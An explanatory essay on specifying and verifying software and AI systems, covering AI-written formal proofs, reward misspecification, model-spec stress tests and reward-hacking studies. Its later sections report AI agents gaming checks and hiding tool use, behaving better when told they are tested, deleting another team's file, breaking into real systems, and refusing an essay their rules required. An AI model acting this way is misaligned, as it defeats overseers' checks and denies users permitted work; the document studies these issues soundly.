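Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. The model wrote Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order of events).

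Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real, but argue that a run like this doesn't answer whether the code is correct. They were writing for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification and so benefits if people think the job still needs experts. Their argument holds up without their authority, though, because finding a bug and proving correctness make different claims:

```
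Bug report:   there is an input on which the real program misbehaves
Proof:        on every input, the model of the program meets the specification
```

If Claude misunderstands the code, it may report a bug that doesn't exist, and a developer can discover the mistake by running the program. The same misunderstanding in a correctness proof may never be discovered. For example, Claude might leave out an error path when it translates the toolkit into Lean, and then prove that the simplified version always works.

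When researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of the code that keeps copies of the Etcd database in agreement, it essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of the original paper on Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code by fixed rules where possible, and running the model and the program on the same inputs to compare them. Andrews and Zhang made this comparison with CPython. Neither step determines which property to prove. For a queue that several parts of a program share, for example, somebody has to decide whether the order of items matters and whether the program can run out of memory.

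It is also unclear how much the formalisation contributed to the 16 fixes. Opus 5.5 might have found many of the same bugs by reading the toolkit carefully. When Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, the simplest methods worked best.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

A translation can also go wrong even when the theorem is right. OpenAI proved in 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two contain different arguments.

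For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem: the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the resulting valid proof, even though the written proof was still wrong.

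They describe two mismatches in OpenAI's work. One concerns a lemma that uses the derivatives of a function F to bound the derivatives of the solution to another equation. Both proofs write the solution as a sum of waves, one for each frequency k on a two-dimensional grid:

| | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of F needed to bound m derivatives of the solution | m + 4 | m + 5 |
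| How fast the terms of the sum shrink, roughly | 1/(1 + size of k)³ | 1/(1 + size of k)⁴ |

Both sums are finite, because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. But Lean's version is weaker, since it needs more information about F. The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where Lean's version has an extra term for how sharply a velocity difference varies from place to place. The two proofs also use substantially different methods.

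Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is wrong. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said in an interview (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*) that people need to trust only Lean's kernel and can also export a proof to other checkers, though they must still validate the theorem itself.

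The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its lemmas, because Lean hasn't checked the four-derivative version. An engineer usually cares less about how a proof works, as long as the specification is right.

Translating a whole text is harder, because every definition and statement has to be right. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. In its paper, Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a reader, Jack McCarthy, wrote that every statement he looked at contained a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. The complaints that Bastounis and colleagues quote concern particular books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26.

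### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, even if it could solve the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

Their example is a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials that a computer can generate. The author picks polynomial number e and writes:

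```
n_e  =  the smallest natural number n for which p_e(n, x1, ..., xk) = 0
        has no solution in natural numbers x1, ..., xk
r_e  =  1 / (n_e + 1)

Claim:  (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2·r_e + 1
```

If r_e exists, the claim is school algebra. For the polynomial 2·x1 − n, a solution exists for n = 0 but not for n = 1, so n_e is 1 and r_e is 1/2. For x1 + x2 − n, a solution exists for every n (x1 = n and x2 = 0), so n_e doesn't exist, and neither does the r_e that the claim is about.

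Lean can accept a translation of the claim anyway. Its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so r_e becomes 1 without an error. An engineering specification that refers to the first moment a sensor signals touchdown could go wrong in the same way, because this function would return 0 for that moment if the sensor never signals.

Bastounis and colleagues say that a faithful translator must refuse the claim when r_e doesn't exist. It therefore has to decide, for any e, whether n_e exists:

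1. For a single n, the translator needs to know whether the equation has a solution. With at least nine unknowns, no program can always work this out.
2. Imagine a machine that solves the halting problem. It could answer that question for any particular n, so the translator could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found an n with no solution.
3. If every n has a solution, this search never ends. Even with the machine, no method can always distinguish that case from one in which the right n is simply further along.

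They extend the result to a hierarchy of increasingly hard problems, where a machine that solves one level can't solve the next. Informally, they conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

The theorem concerns a translator that must give the right answer for every polynomial in an infinite list. It doesn't limit how often a translator succeeds on ordinary text, just as the halting problem doesn't stop Dafny from verifying many useful programs. The result also depends on requiring the translator to refuse in some cases. A translator could instead write "if n_e exists, then the claim holds", which shows the reader the hidden assumption and which Lean can prove for every e. The limit also applies to people, unless they can do something no computer can.

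"Ambiguity" is also used in an unusual sense here, to mean that it is difficult to find out whether a definition refers to anything. "Remove duplicates" is ambiguous in the usual sense, and a model can settle what it means by asking the user.

### Selection and certification

Most of these accounts come from organisations with a product to promote. Anthropic reported on Claude and Google on its own system, while Zellic and Runtime Verification sell security or verification work. This affects which projects outsiders hear about, though not whether a machine-checked proof is valid. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is at least publishing specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove, so other researchers can study some of the failures.

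None of the projects had engineers specify the same software without a language model, so nobody can tell whether the models' specifications had fewer omissions than people's would have had. The 123 libraries are especially weak evidence here, because the developers who wrote the fuzz tests had already decided what to check.

A certifier of aircraft, railway or medical systems would also learn little about intent from these projects. For the haemodialysis machine described earlier, a proof like Anthropic's could show that the control software never crashes. The certifier would still need evidence that 33 to 40°C is a safe range for the patient, that the sensor measures the fluid's actual temperature, and that somebody has asked the nurses what else can go wrong.

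## Incomplete specifications in the training and instruction of AI systems

The software in a haemodialysis machine does what its programmers wrote, but developers specify an AI system's behaviour less directly. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function, which scores what the system does, and training changes the system so that it scores higher. For a language model, they may also write rules in ordinary language, and users then add instructions. Reward functions, rules and instructions can all fail to capture intent in the ways described so far. Training adds another risk, because the resulting system may not do what was specified.

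### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

In 2018, on DeepMind's safety research blog, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues distinguished three specifications, which Analytics India Magazine summarises as wishes, blueprint and behaviour:

- The ideal specification is what people want.
- The design specification is what developers write down and use to build the system.
- The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the system actually does.

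Intent is lost when the design specification differs from the ideal specification. If the revealed specification differs from the design specification, the system has learned something other than what the developers wrote, which can happen even if what they wrote was exactly right.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward was already correct, so rewriting it would not have helped. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as the two readings of "remove duplicates" give the same answer for a list with no repeats.

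### Reward functions

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the gap between what people want and what an AI system is trained to do. For each of four simulations (traffic control, COVID policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), they defined a true reward, which represented the intended goal, and one or more flawed rewards, with nine flawed versions in total. They trained systems on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones, making the models up to 10,000 times larger to test the effect of greater capability.

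| Flaw | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different set of measures | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Measuring only part of the world | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five bad cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the model passed a certain size, so a developer who tested only smaller models would have had little warning.

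In one traffic simulation, the system controlled self-driving cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. Smaller models learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped their cars before the junction so that nobody else had to slow down. Some made-up numbers for 20 ordinary cars and one self-driving car show why that earned a higher reward:

| | The car merges | The car stops |
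|---|---|---|
| Speed of the other 20 cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the self-driving car | 27 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed (rewarded) | 27 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Average time to travel 3 km (wanted), if the stopped car takes 1,000 seconds | 111 s | 143 s |

The reward relied on the domain assumption that a higher average speed means shorter journeys, which is true only while every car keeps moving.

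The COVID reward was incomplete because it counted health and economic harms but left out political ones. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept hospital use and average restrictions low but meant restricting people before they could see much sign of an outbreak.

Whether the insulin case counts as a bad one depends on whose intent is used. The system minimised medical risk, while the "true" reward was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger models lowered the risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger model's treatment still cost more overall. A richer patient might well prefer it for the lower risk, so someone with different priorities could count four bad cases instead of five.

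Because the researchers chose the flaws, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real reward functions go wrong. The flawed and true rewards usually rose and fell together, even in most of the cases that ended badly. The researchers also tried to detect bad systems by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted system. Each detector had at least one task on which it ranked a bad system as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

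Developers now often train language models on a reward learned from people's judgements of answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents such a reward as a mixture:

```
r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

q:  the probability that people would really accept the answer
s:  something the raters rewarded that doesn't make an answer acceptable
α:  how much of the reward reflects q
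```

Suppose s is a confident tone, α is 0.5, and a model gives three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Share before training | q | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and plainly worded | 80% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Confident but often wrong | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Before training, people accept 77% of the answers, and the reward looks good because its correlation with q is 0.72. Training multiplies each answer's share by exp(r/λ) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. At λ = 0.5, acceptance rises to 81% because wrong answers become rarer. At λ = 0.1, it falls to 71%, and it is 50% for a model that gives only the highest-scoring answer. These numbers are invented, but the paper also has an example in which training lowers acceptance although the reward looked predictive.

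### Written rules

AI companies also write long documents about how their models should behave. Where the rules conflict or run out, annotators and training algorithms have to choose, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out. To find such places, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests on which models disagree:

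1. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. One user wants to tell a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.
2. Twelve models from four companies answered over 300,000 such requests.
3. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The spread of the scores measured disagreement.
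4. For samples of these requests, three language models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published rules, and the majority decided.

| 1,000 requests from each group | All five complied | Some complied | None complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

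If no model complied, the problem may be the rules. For some requests with both risky and legitimate uses, answering broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions", so the rules were too strict for any response to comply.

If only some models followed the rules on a request, the rules allowed at least one answer and the other models failed to give one. Assuming the judges were right, this is a gap between the rules and the models' behaviour, and it was far more common than a request on which every model failed. Rewriting the rules might still help, because clearer rules may be easier to learn.

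The rules were also sometimes too weak. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model rightly refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some models also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. Others only refused, which also complied with the rules, much as an empty list satisfied some of the postconditions described earlier.

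The judges often interpreted the rules differently. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. On the requests with the most disagreement, all the models broke the rules in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to count an answer as a violation. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's o3 found no false statement in the answer, but Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omissions themselves as a breach of factual accuracy.

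Disagreement between models can't reveal mistakes that they all share. Comparing several translations of one requirement had the same weakness. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the rules required them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues could find this conflict only by comparing the responses with the rules. They also wrote their requests to provoke conflicts, so none of these percentages applies to everyday use.

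### Misreading a task and exploiting its check

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A system might do this because it misread the task, or because it understood what people wanted and took a shortcut anyway. Better wording should help with misreading but may do little about deliberate shortcuts.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which the OpenAI model Astra was told it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" against a top chess program. Only a win counted, and Astra had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this. Hoang then tried 41 other versions of the instructions, none of which prohibited the engine. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning",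 Astra used the engine in one game out of ten and lost the other nine.

Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence than it seemed that Astra knowingly broke the rules, since "your ability" could include the ability to use tools. But Astra may have understood what the testers wanted and used the engine only because nothing clearly ruled it out. Researchers could test this by first asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether using an engine would count as its own ability. Brendan Long replied to Hoang that someone with a real task can't try every wording to see which one works.

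Other results are harder to explain as misreading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, although the line did not explain what the task required. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

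*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) is a much larger study, with 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. They could have taken the acceptance as a sign that whoever set the task didn't mind. But 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, which they should have taken as a sign of the opposite.

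### What cheating rates measure

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios that each model attempted five times. The rate was 0.8%, or about one run in 125, for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

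These figures don't show how often intent gets lost, partly because they combine different causes. Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent may have known it shouldn't delete the file, or it may have missed a requirement that a human colleague would have taken for granted.

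As with the specification benchmarks, testers can't detect violations of a requirement they forgot themselves. Efroni makes detection more reliable by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, but the program detects only those loopholes.

Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% on a benchmark that peralice and colleagues are developing, but the two models cheated at the same rate in Gray Swan's scenarios.

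Asking the models afterwards doesn't settle what they understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of its capability tests. According to CyberScoop, when users challenged the models, fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong. A model could fail to say so because it never saw the rule as applying, or because it was defending a choice it had made knowingly.

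Collections of incidents have similar limits. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against what users wanted, so it leaves out misunderstandings. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 user reports, of which a language model labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Users may complain more often about agents overstepping a request than about agents gaming a check, but nobody has verified the reports.

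One group of incidents fits the engineering pattern closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The instructions therefore relied on a false domain assumption, that every machine the models could reach was simulated and could be attacked without harm. A clearer statement of the task would not have corrected this assumption, although a model that noticed signs of the real internet could have stopped.

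### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using three components to provide formal guarantees for AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with two of the proposal's authors, describes the verifier as checking whether the system's proposed actions would have acceptable results according to the world model.

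This has the same form as Zave and Jackson's entailment:

```
world model (W), the AI system's behaviour (S)  ⊢  safety specification (R)
```

The objection is that W and R can fail in all the same ways as in ordinary engineering. Ariane 5's engineers misjudged the range of one number in a rocket they had designed themselves. A world model for a general-purpose AI system would have to cover people, markets and diseases, and the system's safety specification would need to include harms nobody has thought of.

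Part of the proposal's answer is that its guarantees are quantitative, so they can allow for uncertainty. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and the chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters is δ. Then:

```
chance of harm  ≤  ε + δ
```

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the bound is still about one in a hundred. The verifier can make ε tiny, but δ has to come from observation and judgement. "Harm" here means only what the safety specification counts as harm.

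Engineers can reduce δ by making the world model more cautious. In the railway example, the proof assumed that trains travel at less than 72 km/h. If the proof allowed for trains at up to 200 km/h, the gate would have to start closing when a train was about 556 metres away instead of 200. A train at 72 km/h would then arrive 28 seconds after the gate started closing instead of 10, so drivers would wait longer. A world model that allowed for everything an AI system might cause could make the system too restricted to be useful.

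Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the main alternatives are inadequate. Developers who rely on testing also make assumptions about the world, usually without writing them down, and a written assumption is easier to challenge. This is a good argument for attempting a world model, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one accurate enough. The case is stronger for narrower uses. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has a programme on safety guarantees for AI that manages cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines and infrastructure). Tested models of many of these systems already exist.

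### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software had a single task, and engineers could have listed most of the ways a leg sensor might behave. A language model, by contrast, may be asked for a story about shoplifting, a bank's lending formula and a piece of Rust code within a minute. Nobody can write a separate rule for each situation, so developers write general rules, which are more likely to conflict than specific ones.

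Gaps in a specification are more dangerous when a system is optimised to satisfy it. In the verified distributed systems, programmers wrote sensible code despite the specification errors, but training can produce a system that sacrifices whatever the reward leaves out, as in the omitted-attributes theorem.

Unlike the lander's software, a language model can often work out what its instructions leave unsaid. An agent clearing a shared store could check who was using each file, or ask. But models often guess when a request is ambiguous, so developers can't assume that they will use this ability. A model can also use it to infer what people are checking, and Fable 5.2's lower cheating rate when told about the benchmark suggests that it may behave better under test than in use. By contrast, the lander's leg sensors gave false signals in tests and probably on Mars too.
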